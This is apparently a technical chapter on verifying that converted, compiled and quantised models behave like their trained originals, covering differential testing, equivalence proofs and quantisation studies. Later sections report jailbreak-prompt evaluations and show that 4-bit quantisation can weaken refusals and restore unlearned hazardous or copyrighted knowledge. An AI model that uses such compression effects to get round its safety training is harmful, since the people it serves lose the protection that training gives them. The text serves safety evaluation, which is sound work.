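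A model can have a valid signature, accurate provenance and a complete bill of materials and still give wrong answers. Suppose exporter 2.9 pads images on the wrong side. The build service correctly records that this exporter turned 7c1e into b40a, and the company signs the result. None of these tools runs the model on an image, so none can reveal the fault. In the warehouse manifest, the detection rates are the only evidence about behaviour. A signature on them would show who reported 96.8%, but not whether the figure is right. These records also don't show which build a remote server is running. Establishing that may require hardware attestation.

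### How much history is enough

Durand and colleagues argue that certification needs only two kinds of record: the architecture, hyperparameters and weights needed to recreate the model, and the certification data set, a test set that developers never see. They encourage companies to track the training data and everything else internally, but think this may be less important for certification.

Their main reason is that the same training data can produce many different models, so the data do not show whether a particular one is safe. They prefer to test the finished model as a black box, much as engineers qualify hardware. They also accept quantisation during conversion, because they calculate the final scores on the converted model.

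EASA goes further and, under objective CM-01, asks applicants to apply configuration management (identifying every item and controlling changes to it) to all the data from the model's life cycle. This includes keeping fixed reference versions, reporting problems, being able to reproduce results and archiving records for a set period. The items include all the collected data, the training, validation and test sets behind the final model, and every tool that transformed the data.

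EASA does not justify this list item by item, but other objectives depend on it. Applicants must provide evidence that their training process is reproducible and confirm that all three data sets were appropriate, and they can do neither without the data. The records also help after an accident. If the warehouse detector misses a person in a yellow jacket, investigators can check whether the training set contained any yellow jackets.

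The shorter list also leaves gaps in the black-box argument itself. Durand and colleagues want applicants to verify that no certification image was used in development. A reviewer cannot confirm this from a copy of the certification set without a record of the training data or of who had access to the images. They propose having a separate team hold the certification set and keeping all images from one landing on the same side of the split. This is sensible, but a reviewer would still need the access records to confirm that it was done.

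The number of attempts matters too. In their process, the certification team returns the results to the developers, who may improve the model and resubmit it. Suppose an inadequate model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If developers submit ten such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. EASA warns that further rounds of development may invalidate a test set and force the applicant to create a new one. A reviewer who sees only the final model and the test set cannot know how many earlier models failed.

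The runway detector also shows how much a black-box test may depend on other tools. The detector may fail at most once in 10,000 approaches, and showing this by sampling alone would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. The certification set has only 3,488 images from nine flights. Durand and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rate with simulated approaches, so the simulator and its version also need to be recorded.

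The two positions are closer for purchased models. For these models, EASA applies its data-management objectives only to the buyer's test set and lets the buyer rely on the seller's documentation for several training objectives. CM-01 still applies, with particular attention to the versions of the model and its documentation.

How much history the traceability link needs depends on whether the tests ran on the shipped build or on the earlier snapshot. A company that tests every required property on the shipped build can do without most conversion records, although it will find failures harder to explain. If it reuses any result from the snapshot, it needs a record of every step between the snapshot and the build. Training data are useful mainly for showing that the tests were independent and for explaining failures, rather than for the traceability link. If cost or privacy law prevents a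 company from keeping the data, it can at least keep a hash of each image and a log of who had access. It can use the hashes to find exact copies of test images in the training set, but not neighbouring frames from the same video, so it should also record which video each image came from.

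## Checking conversion and compilation

Engineers use differential testing to find faults that a manifest cannot show. They run the trained model and its deployed version on the same inputs and compare the results.

### Running both versions on the same inputs

A full comparison has five steps:

1. Fix the inputs, the tolerance and the settings of both versions before running anything.
2. Give both versions the same raw inputs, such as camera images, and let each use its own input processing. Compare the final outputs.
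3. Feed both models identical prepared arrays and compare again. If the difference disappears, the input processing caused it.
4. If a difference remains, compare the intermediate results layer by layer to find where it starts.
5. Repeat the comparison on the target hardware, with the final build and the batch sizes it will use.

Many errors come from the input processing, so a check that skips step 2 and starts from saved arrays can miss them. In *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) made 36 conversions of three image classifiers between four frameworks. The same team reports in *FetaFix* (2023) that 11 conversions failed and 15 produced a model that labelled some images differently. The choice of input processing was decisive in nine cases.

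Such errors are easy to make. One version of a classifier may take pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and another may take values scaled from −1 to 1. A mid-grey pixel of value 128 becomes about 0.50 on the first scale and about 0.00 on the second. A model given the wrong scale still runs and returns labels, but more of them are wrong.

The test inputs should include ordinary cases from normal use, boundary cases and rare cases. Boundary cases include the smallest and largest permitted values, an input of all zeros, and image sizes that the pooling windows do not fit exactly, because Keras and PyTorch pad such images differently. An 8-bit version may also match the trained model's outputs until an intermediate value leaves the calibrated range and the software clips it. Rare cases include fog, sensor faults and, for a classifier, images where the top two scores almost tie.

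Batch size can change a compiled model's decisions, even for small classifiers. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran slightly altered images through compiled models 256 at a time and then one at a time. With TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler, 4 of 25,088 decisions changed for a handwritten-digit classifier and 1 of 25,600 for a house-number classifier. TensorRT chooses its kernels according to the batch size. With TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, no decisions changed. A team that tests in large batches but deploys with single images should therefore repeat the test with single images.

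### Finding where the versions diverge

If the final outputs differ by more than the tolerance, engineers can save the result of each layer in both versions. Suppose one image gives these differences:

| After layer | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| 1, convolution | 0.0000003 |
| 2, activation | 0.0000003 |
| 3, pooling | 1.7 |
| 4, convolution | 0.9 |

The pooling layer is the most likely source of the fault. To check this, an engineer gives the deployed version's pooling layer the trained model's output from layer 2. If the large difference remains, the fault is in the pooling layer itself. Without this check, the engineer could mistake a layer that only amplifies a small earlier error for a faulty one.

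Later layers can also hide an error. A ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so if the two versions of the model compute −3 and −1, both become 0. On another image they might compute −3 and 2, and the error would then reach the output. Comparing the versions layer by layer is therefore useful even when their final outputs agree.

Compilers merge layers, and the intermediate results inside a merged group may never exist, so engineers can compare results only at the end of the group. If they configure the compiler to save an extra intermediate result, it may stop merging those layers, and any fault caused by the merging would then disappear. Anthropic had a similar problem with a fault that depended on whether debugging tools were on. The final comparison should therefore use the exact build that will ship.

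Another way to locate a fault is to compare outputs after each transformation. *DiTOX* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) does this for the ONNX Optimizer, a separate tool from ONNX Runtime. The optimizer has 47 passes, each of which makes one kind of change to the graph, such as removing an unused operation. *DiTOX* first applies the default passes together and compares the optimised model's outputs with the original's. If they differ, it applies each pass alone to a fresh copy of the original to find the one responsible. This search would miss a fault that arises only when two passes interact, so engineers should also add the passes one by one in their normal order.

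Louloudakis and Rajan tested 130 published models. With default settings, the optimiser crashed on 12 of them or produced a model that would not run. It changed the outputs of 28 of the 93 classifiers and 5 of the 30 models that detect or outline objects. Of the seven text models, only GPT-2 had different outputs, and the difference was negligible.

The differences in the classifiers were less serious than the figure suggests, because the highest-ranked class never changed. Only the lists of the top five or ten classes differed. For eight of the twelve affected classifier designs, the top-ten list changed for at most 0.05% of 5,500 images, or about three images. Rounding could have caused these changes by swapping classes with nearly equal scores. But one version of ResNet-50 had a different top-ten list for 13% of images, which is too many to dismiss. This matters only if the rest of the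 system uses the lower-ranked classes.

The object detectors show more clearly why the choice of measure matters. For YOLOv3, the original and optimised models agreed on more than 99% of detections, but their bounding boxes overlapped by only 85% on average. The optimised model would have passed a test that only counted matching detections, but a robot that uses the boxes to steer around people might behave differently with the optimised model than with the original.

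One of the two causes was the merging of batch normalisation into the preceding convolution. In EfficientNet-Lite4, the optimiser wrote out the normalisation formula as several separate operations instead of producing a single convolution with adjusted weights. The other cause was a silent upgrade of the file from ONNX format version 3 to version 4. The manifest should therefore record the format version before and after each step.

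### Crashes and silent changes

A crash during conversion delays a project, but the team knows about it and cannot ship the result. A silent change produces a model that loads, runs and gives wrong answers. Studies of converters and compilers find both:

| Study | Faults counted | Crashes | Wrong models or results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NNSmith* (2022) | 72 bugs in compilers and an exporter | 55 | 17 |
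| *WhiteFox* (2023) | 101 compiler bugs | 6 | 37 |
| Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning* | 200 reported converter failures | 112 | 65 |
| Louloudakis and Rajan | 15 bugs in the ONNX Optimizer | 12 | 2 |

The shares vary widely, partly because the studies searched differently and used different categories. *WhiteFox*, for example, counts 48 failed optimisations separately from crashes. Jajal and colleagues relied on problems that users had reported and developers had fixed, and users are more likely to notice a crash than a slightly wrong number. The true share of silent faults among converter failures may therefore be higher than 65 in 200.

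These counts also do not measure how likely a conversion is to go wrong. To estimate that, Jajal and colleagues took 1,761 published models that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow and tried to convert both forms to ONNX. Of the 3,522 attempts, 798 failed in a wrapper program before reaching the converters. The converters failed on another 85, and ONNX Runtime could not load 46 of the results. Of the 2,593 converted models that ran, 20 (about 0.8%) gave outputs that differed from the original's by more than the threshold.

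Jajal and colleagues also generated 3,544 artificial networks with unusual combinations of operations, of which only 1,244 ran. They report that 320 gave different outputs after conversion, which is 26% of the networks that ran and 9% of all those generated.

These rates depend on a very strict threshold of 0.0000001 for the largest difference. The next 32-bit number above 1 is about 0.00000012 larger, so two outputs near 1 can exceed the threshold by differing only in the last binary digit. The helicopter weight estimator's PowerPC version would have counted as a mismatch, even though its largest difference of 0.0000007 was well within its tolerance. Some of the 320 mismatches are therefore probably harmless rounding. But the test of published models used only the sample inputs their owners supplied, so it could also have missed real faults.

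The converters' problems were related to the order of operations rather than to particular operations. Nearly all the operations in the mismatched networks also appeared in networks that converted correctly, but 312 of the 320 mismatched networks contained a sequence of operations that never occurred in the correctly converted ones. The converters' test suites contained very few of the sequences found in mismatched networks. Testing each operation alone is therefore not enough, and a converter's record on common models is weak evidence that it will convert an unusual architecture correctly.

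Even models with the same architecture do not always convert in the same way. Among the published versions of the language model T5, 183 TensorFlow conversions succeeded and 121 failed in the wrapper or the converter. Jajal and colleagues could not explain why. A successful conversion of one snapshot is therefore weak evidence about the next, and the comparison should be repeated after every retraining.

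### Testing the compiler itself

Comparing the trained model with its deployed version cannot reveal a fault that both share. If both use the same faulty library for an operation, they give the same wrong answer. Engineers can find some of these faults by checking results against a mathematical rule that any correct result must obey. For example, the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4 must equal the sum of 1 and 2 plus the sum of 3 and 4. Small whole numbers are best for this test because the computer can represent them and their sums exactly, so rounding cannot cause a false alarm.

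Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons*, had AI agents write such tests for three compilers. They gave the agents 16 kinds of check and the conditions under which each is valid. For example, checking that the result stays the same when the two inputs are swapped is valid for addition but not for subtraction. A second agent reviewed each test before it ran. The tests found 96 distinct causes of failure, 25 of which led to silent wrong outputs. Without these checks, reviews and feedback, the same agents found none of those 25.

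The method also misses faults. When Qiu and colleagues ran it on 161 versions of the TVM compiler with known faults, it detected 100. Some alarms were also hard to interpret. In one set of tests on TVM, 48 of 80 alarms occurred because the compiler used a correct formula with more rounding error than the test allowed. Such an alarm identifies an operation that the team should test with extreme values, but it does not prove that the deployed version is unsafe.

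Test generators can also target the optimisations themselves. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) builds new test models from patterns in the tests that TVM's and ONNX Runtime's developers wrote for their optimisations. A deployment team can do something similar on a smaller scale by listing the operations and merges in its model and testing those combinations with several array sizes.

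### Limiting how often decisions change

The sampling calculation for the helicopter model assumed that the team chose the number of samples in advance. A team may instead prefer to check the results as they arrive and stop as soon as they look good enough, but each check adds to the risk of a wrong conclusion. If the team plans 100 checks and wants to keep the total risk to at most 1%, one safe solution, which Li and colleagues use, is to allow each check a risk of 0.01%.

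The method takes a threshold θ, a margin η and an acceptable risk δ. It returns one of three verdicts about p, the probability that the two versions disagree:

- **Accept:** the evidence shows that p is at most θ.
- **Reject:** the evidence shows that p is greater than θ + η.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence supports neither conclusion before the samples run out.

The maximum number of samples is approximately

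N = (√(3θ) + √(2(θ + η)))² / η² × ln(1/δ).

With θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and δ = 1%, this gives a maximum of 22,105 samples, each run once through both models. If θ and η are ten times smaller, the maximum is ten times larger. The test usually needs far fewer samples when the versions almost always agree, because it can stop early.

Li and colleagues ran 840 checks with a threshold of 0.1%, each on one input and one compiler. They accepted 817, rejected 4 and reached no conclusion on 19. These results are encouraging, but they cover only random noise around each input. A rejection shows that the versions disagree, but the compiler may not have a bug, because harmless rounding can change a decision when two scores are almost tied.

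A safety case usually needs a limit for the inputs the system will meet in use. The same test can provide one if the team can draw independent samples from recorded flights or real requests. The test also works for any event with a yes-or-no answer, so the team can define disagreement as a difference larger than the tolerance. But the deployed version must give the same answer to the same input every time, which rules out a language-model server whose answers depend on the rest of the batch.

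### Using tools that leave less to check

Most deployment programs are interpreters, which load a model and decide while it runs which processor handles each operation. Gauffriau and colleagues point out that such a program may also quantise some matrix multiplications at run time. A comparison made during one run might therefore not cover the calculation in a later run, especially if another program is using one of the processors.

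A code generator avoids this by turning the model description into ordinary source code before deployment. Gauffriau and colleagues want a person to be able to trace the generated code back to the exported model, and engineers to be able to work out the longest time the code can take to run. Working out that time requires a fixed order of operations and fixed places in memory, which also makes the results easier to reproduce.

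They illustrate the format with LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Its description lists 13 operations and names the result of each. The line for the third result, o3, specifies max pooling with two-by-two windows and no padding. If the generator keeps these names and this order, a reviewer can find the loop that computes o3 and check that it uses the same window and padding. The names also provide natural points for a layer-by-layer comparison. In a heavily optimised GPU program, one piece of code may carry out several operations in an order that is hard to match to the description.

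ACETONE and onnx2c are open-source C code generators. Valot and colleagues used both to generate code for the model that estimates loads on an aircraft, then compiled the code for the PowerPC processor without optimisation. On the 2,000 test samples, each version's output differed from the trained model's by at most 0.0000007. Because two independent generators gave similar results, a serious fault in either one is less likely. However, both worked from the same exported file, so only the comparison with the trained model could have revealed a fault in the exporter.

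These simple generators produce unoptimised code, which runs more slowly, and they support only some operations, so the team had to rebuild the 2025 weight estimator by hand. A small toolchain therefore reduces the work of checking only if it supports the model. Otherwise, the team avoids possible compiler faults but may introduce mistakes through its own manual edits.

Valot and colleagues mention three grounds for believing that a converted model is equivalent to the original: a qualified tool, a tool with enough experience in service, or a review of the two models. Qualifying a tool means using requirements and tests to show that a particular version does what its users rely on it to do. In aviation, qualification matters most when nobody checks the tool's output. It can be worthwhile for a generator that a company will use for years, but is less so for a machine-learning compiler that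 changes every few weeks. Service experience is less persuasive for models with unusual sequences of operations, given what Jajal and colleagues found.

The third option is often the most practical, because checking one translation can be much easier than showing that the translator can be trusted for every possible model. Compiler engineers call this translation validation. For example, when an optimiser folds a normalisation into a convolution, a separate checker can calculate the merged weights and offset from the original layers, then confirm that the optimised file contains one layer with those values. Such a checker would have rejected the optimised EfficientNet-Lite4, because it contained several operations where there should have been one.

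The checker needs to include the rule for merging layers but not the optimiser's logic for when to apply it, so it can be short enough for a person to review. It has to run on every build, and it works only if the compiler exposes the graph before and after each change. With a closed compiler, the team can compare only the compiler's input with its final output.

### What a full proof of equivalence would state

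All these tests leave some inputs untried. A full proof would cover every input x in a region X, such as all combinations of 20 sensor readings within their permitted ranges:

|f₂(x) − f₁(x)| ≤ e for every x in X.

Here, f₁ is the trained model, f₂ is the deployed version and e is the tolerance set earlier. With such a proof, the team would no longer need to ask whether it had enough samples or whether they were representative enough.

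Activation functions make it hard to find the largest difference between two networks. If we know which ReLUs are on (passing a positive number through unchanged) and which are off (returning zero), each network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the largest difference is easy to find. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks agree within a tolerance is coNP-complete. One input on which the networks differ by more than the tolerance is enough to show that they disagree, and it can be checked quickly, but no known method can quickly prove for every pair of networks that no such input exists.

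Tools can still succeed on particular networks, because many of the patterns never occur or can be handled together. Tools published between 2020 and 2024 mostly dealt with networks of a few hundred to a few thousand neurons, often over small regions. One common benchmark is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. That is a realistic size for some avionics models but not for a large camera system or a language model.

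Rounding is another problem, because many verification tools treat numbers as exact. If a compiler only changes the order of additions, the exact function stays the same, so a proof that the two versions are equivalent is trivial and does not cover rounding differences in the deployed version. A complete proof would have to model the number format, the order of operations and the hardware unit that performs each one. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of their error limit to future work, even for their small models.

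### Proving smaller claims

A proof about a small region of inputs is much easier. Suppose a ReLU receives 2a − b + 1, and both a and b are within 0.1 of 1. The result must lie between 1.7 and 2.3, so this ReLU is always on and the tool can skip the other case. If most of the network's ReLUs are similarly fixed, few on/off patterns remain to check. The proof then covers every small disturbance around one input, including those that random noise would be unlikely to produce, but it does not cover inputs outside that region.

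Engineers can also calculate a limit on quantisation error by hand. If the step between stored values is s, rounding moves each weight by at most s/2. For a layer that adds up n products, with inputs no larger than X, the output changes by at most

n × X × s/2.

With 20 inputs between −1 and 1 and a step of 0.0078, the limit is 0.078. A ReLU never increases a difference, but the next layer can. If that layer adds up 50 such results with weights of 0.2, the difference can grow by a factor of 50 × 0.2 = 10, to 0.78, before the layer's own rounding is included. The weight estimator's corrected tolerance was about 0.003, so a limit like this would be useless for it.

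With 16 bits, the step is about 257 times smaller, and the same calculation gives a limit of 0.003. The actual error is usually well below the limit because individual errors partly cancel. The limit is still useful when it is below the tolerance, because it holds for every permitted input. But it assumes that the code implements the formula correctly, so a comparison test is still needed.

Another proof concerns models split across several processors, such as an ordinary processor core and a programmable chip. Gauffriau and colleagues describe the calculation as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens show which values are ready. An instruction can run only when all its inputs have tokens, and it then produces a token for its result. They prove that the nets for the separate parts, once connected, behave like the net for the whole model.

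Such a proof rules out design errors such as one processor reading a value before another has written it, which tests can easily miss because the timing varies. It does not cover differences in rounding between chips or mistakes in the code that implements the design. The method also works only for networks without feedback, so it would not apply to the recurrent weight estimator.

Machine-checked proofs are making some of this work more reliable, as in SONNX's collection of operations with proved C code. A proof about one operation or merging rule applies to every model that uses it. Such proofs could cover a simple generator step by step, but they do not yet cover a complete optimised build. In October 2026, Li and colleagues were still using statistical tests to compare compiled models with the originals.

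### Combining the checks

No single method covers everything between the trained model and the deployed version. For a small embedded model, a reasonable minimum is to compare the two versions from raw input on the target hardware, compare them layer by layer, and review each transformation. Proofs are worth adding where a rare error could cause serious harm and the model is small enough to make them feasible.

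| Check | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Converting and loading the model | Crashes and unsupported operations | Wrong outputs |
| Comparing outputs from raw input | Wrong scaling, colour order or model output on the tested inputs | Errors on other inputs and faults that both versions share |
| Comparing layer by layer | The first faulty layer and errors that later layers hide | Faults inside merged layers or ones that disappear during debugging |
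| Comparing after each optimisation pass | The pass that changed the output | Faults that need several passes, unless the team also adds them in order |
| Checking mathematical rules | Wrong operations, even when both versions share them | Wrong weights and input processing |
| Repeating the tests on the target | Differences caused by the compiler, chip or batch size | Differences under untested settings |
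| Sampling with a fixed risk of error | Disagreement clearly above the chosen rate | Rarer disagreement and inputs unlike the samples |
| Reviewing code or validating each translation | Missing, extra or wrongly configured operations | Rounding and faults introduced by later tools |
| Calculating an error limit | Number formats that cannot guarantee the tolerance | Programming mistakes |
| Proving equivalence with exact numbers | Any mathematical difference larger than the tolerance within the region | Rounding, compiler faults and wrong input processing |

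## Checking a compressed model

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the models that developers evaluated. According to Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), a third party often makes the copy with a single command, and people usually check only its capability. Nobody can yet prove that such a copy matches an original with billions of weights, so evidence about its safety has to come from tests.

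### How quantisation works

Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model without training it again. In the version described by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, the step size, or scale Δ, is the largest absolute weight in a group divided by 2ᴺ⁻¹, where N is the number of bits. Each weight w then becomes

Δ × round(w/Δ).

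Suppose the largest weight in a group is −0.80. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.80/8 = 0.1, and four of the weights change as follows:

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Weight in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give −0.55 and the rounded ones give −0.60. With 8 bits, the scale would be 0.00625, and no weight would change by more than about 0.003.

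One large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the first weight were −1.60, the scale would double and −0.12 would become −0.20. Software therefore uses small groups, each with its own scale, but the scales take up space. Kaya's default 4-bit builds use groups of 64 and average 4.5 bits per weight.

GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods, also use calibration data. They run sample text through the model and choose the rounding or the scales that change its results least on that text. If the fourth input in the example is almost always zero in the sample, the method can ignore the error in the fourth weight. If dangerous requests make that input large, the error could affect the answers that matter for safety. Zhang and colleagues note that the sample often comes from general sources such as Wikipedia. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, points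 out that developers choose the sample to preserve capability, so it carries no information about bias. Calibration can also go badly wrong. Kaya had to exclude a GPTQ build of one model because it no longer worked properly.

Compressing a model changes the function it computes. For a regression model, engineers can compare the change in outputs with an error budget. They have no such budget for a property like "refuses dangerous requests", so they need to test the compressed model for that property.

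### Answer flips and paired comparison

As with classifiers, a model's score can stay the same after compression even though its answers change. If compression turns 50 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but 10% of the outcomes have changed. As *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains, the flip rate is the sum of the two kinds of change (5% + 5%), while the change in accuracy is their difference (5% − 5%). If the new errors concern drug doses and the new correct answers concern film trivia, the compressed model has a serious problem that its average accuracy does not show.

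Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues called these changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They compared six quantisation schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which used 8-bit weights and kept intermediate values at 16 bits, had negligible flips.

Dutta and colleagues explain why the gains nearly cancel the losses by the gap in probability between a model's two most probable answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap for Llama 2 70B averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its wrong answers. If a third of the 53 changed to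 the correct option by chance, accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points.

Models with many flips also did worse on a written conversation test, so flips can be a sign of real damage, but some are harmless. Kaya made 8-bit copies of three small chat models and had another language model judge whether each reply complied with a harmful request. The judgement changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall compliance rate did not change significantly. A flip count therefore shows that two versions behave differently, but not that one is less safe.

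A paired comparison tests whether the changes lean in one direction. Both versions receive the same prompts, and McNemar's test calculates how likely chance alone is to split the changed outcomes at least as unevenly as observed. Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit copy 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying. The original complied with 54 prompts that the copy did not, and the copy complied with 13 that the original did not. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million tests.

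Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The copy complied 10.3 percentage points less often, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Two separate sets of 400 prompts would have given a margin of about 7 points, because differences between the prompts would have added noise.

### Refusals after compression

The 4-bit Llama copy may look safer than the original, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and the original Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content in 18.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for its 4-bit copy. Human labels suggested an even larger increase. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

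To find the cause, Kaya changed the weights by the same amount in other patterns. Shuffled and random errors had an average effect close to zero, while reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the sign of the estimated effect. The direction of the shift therefore depended on the particular rounding errors, not just their size. When Kaya halved the errors in Llama, the model's jailbreak compliance rate was 5.8 points lower than the original's, but it predicted reference text almost as well, so a quality check would probably have missed the change.

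*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports much larger losses in some of the 51 combinations of model and number format it covers. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points while a standard quality score held roughly steady or improved. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ. Many other builds barely changed. Among 16 builds in the 5-, 6- and 8-bit formats of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, the judged refusal rate never moved by more than 2.7 points.

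The two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports that the refusal rate on harmful requests was 21 to 23 percentage points lower for the model's AWQ and GPTQ copies. Kaya found no significant shift for the AWQ copy, and a 5.2-point drop in the GPTQ copy's rate of compliance with jailbreaks. Both results could be correct, because the prompts and the quantisation software differed. A published result for one GPTQ copy is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both have the same name. The studies agree more closely on Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format in llama.cpp, for which neither found a shift of 3 points or more.

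### Stereotypes at eight, four and three bits

Large differences in the number of bits matter. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantised models on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Eight-bit quantisation significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Even where an overall score did not change significantly, up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased. Most flips occurred where the original model's uncertainty was high.

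Overall scores can also hide opposite changes for different groups. Hua and colleagues found that, across the compressed copies of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, biased responses fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men.

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) compares three models at five levels of precision on 12,148 questions. The questions do not give enough information for an answer, so the correct choice is always "unknown". Each version answered every question five times. The table gives the share of questions on which the compressed version chose the stereotyped answer at least once, counting only questions on which the original never chose it. The last column gives the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

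| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 28% |

Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity but almost three times Qwen's share of newly stereotyped questions. This measure starts from questions with no stereotyped answers, so it can only go up, and random sampling alone would produce a few stereotyped answers. The 8-bit column includes these chance changes and stays below 1%, so they cannot explain much of the 3-bit column. The average share of stereotyped answers also rose, from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at 3 bits.

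A model labelled "3-bit" may store more than 3 bits per weight, because many builds keep sensitive parts, such as the output layer, at higher precision. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) measured how many bits per weight each model file stores, and found 4.01 and 4.31 in two builds labelled "3-bit".

Ferrara asked models to continue articles that open with a stereotype, and counted how often they challenged, corrected or declined it. At full precision, Qwen3.6-27B did so in 86% of answers and Gemma-4-31B in 63%. The table shows how this rate changed in eight of the compressed builds:

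| Build | Bits on the label | Measured bits per weight | Change in rebuttals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8 | 8.51 | −1.1 |
| Qwen | 4 | 5.24 | +1.4 |
| Qwen | 3 | 4.31 | 0.0 |
| Gemma | 3 | 4.01 | +4.4 |
| Qwen | 2 | 2.79 | −24.8 |
| Qwen | 1.75 | 2.27 | −53.7 |
| Gemma | 2 | 2.22 | −27.6 |
| Bonsai, trained from Qwen | 1 | 1.13 | −28.4 |

The losses took different forms. A quarter of the 2.79-bit Qwen build's answers merely repeated the opening, and rebuttals fell by only 3 points among the rest. This build passed the refusal and multiple-choice checks, which do not require long answers. Gemma at 2.22 bits and the 1-bit model endorsed the stereotype more often, by 17 and 20 points respectively. When a second judge model was used, Gemma's increase was only 5 points.

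In the August 2026 article, Ferrara warned that compressed models pass short safety checks but produce unprompted stereotypes in 24% to 27% of open-ended answers. That rate hardly varied with the level of compression. The QuantiBias paper reports a similar rate for the full-precision Qwen model on the same kind of request, 27% or 30% depending on the judge. The figure is therefore a reason to test open-ended answers, but not evidence that compression caused the stereotypes. Ferrara also wrote that labels understate how far builds have been compressed. The paper's measurements contradict this, because every quantised build stored more bits per weight than its label states.

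In these two model families, builds with at least 4.0 measured bits rebutted stereotypes about as often as the originals, while builds with 2.8 or fewer did so much less often. Ferrara states the first result more strongly, as "at least as often", but accepts that the tests do not establish equivalence. According to one judge, endorsements on a second set of requests also rose by 2 to 3 points in both "3-bit" builds. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits. The 3-bit models of Rath and Maliakkal probably fall in this range, so their results do not contradict Ferrara's. They would have about 3.5 bits if their software stored the scales as it did for Kaya.

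### Removed knowledge can return

Developers sometimes use unlearning, which adjusts a trained model's weights, to remove private data, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation can largely undo it. With unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. One test scored how closely a model reproduced the text when continuing passages from the Harry Potter books. Unlearning reduced the score from 99.8 to 0.4. The unlearned model scored 0.9 when quantised to 8 bits and 66.0 when quantised to 4 bits.

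This happens because these methods change each weight very little. Suppose unlearning moves the weight of 0.33 in the earlier example to 0.32. With 4 bits, both values become 0.30, so quantisation erases the edit. With 8 bits, they become different integers, 53 and 51. An edit survives only if it moves the weight across a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly, an edit of 0.01 with a scale of 0.1 crosses a boundary about 10% of the time. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 99.9% of weights stayed within the same boundaries after unlearning.

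*DurableUn* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that removed knowledge did not return at 8 bits. At 4 bits, it did return for all four methods that had removed most of it. The method that had removed the most had the largest relative rebound, and its score for remembered material rose from 0.008 to 0.151. Accuracy on the material the models were meant to keep hardly changed, so a quality check would not have revealed the problem.

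Some newer unlearning methods are more robust to quantisation. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, train a small set of added weights with larger steps, then merge them into the model before quantising it. In one of their tests on Llama 2 7B, the model still reproduced almost none of the removed text at 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method also remained effective at 8 and 4 bits, including for hazardous knowledge, though 4-bit models lost some general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed results at 4 bits. The score for removed knowledge fell on a set of books but rose by 9 points on news articles.

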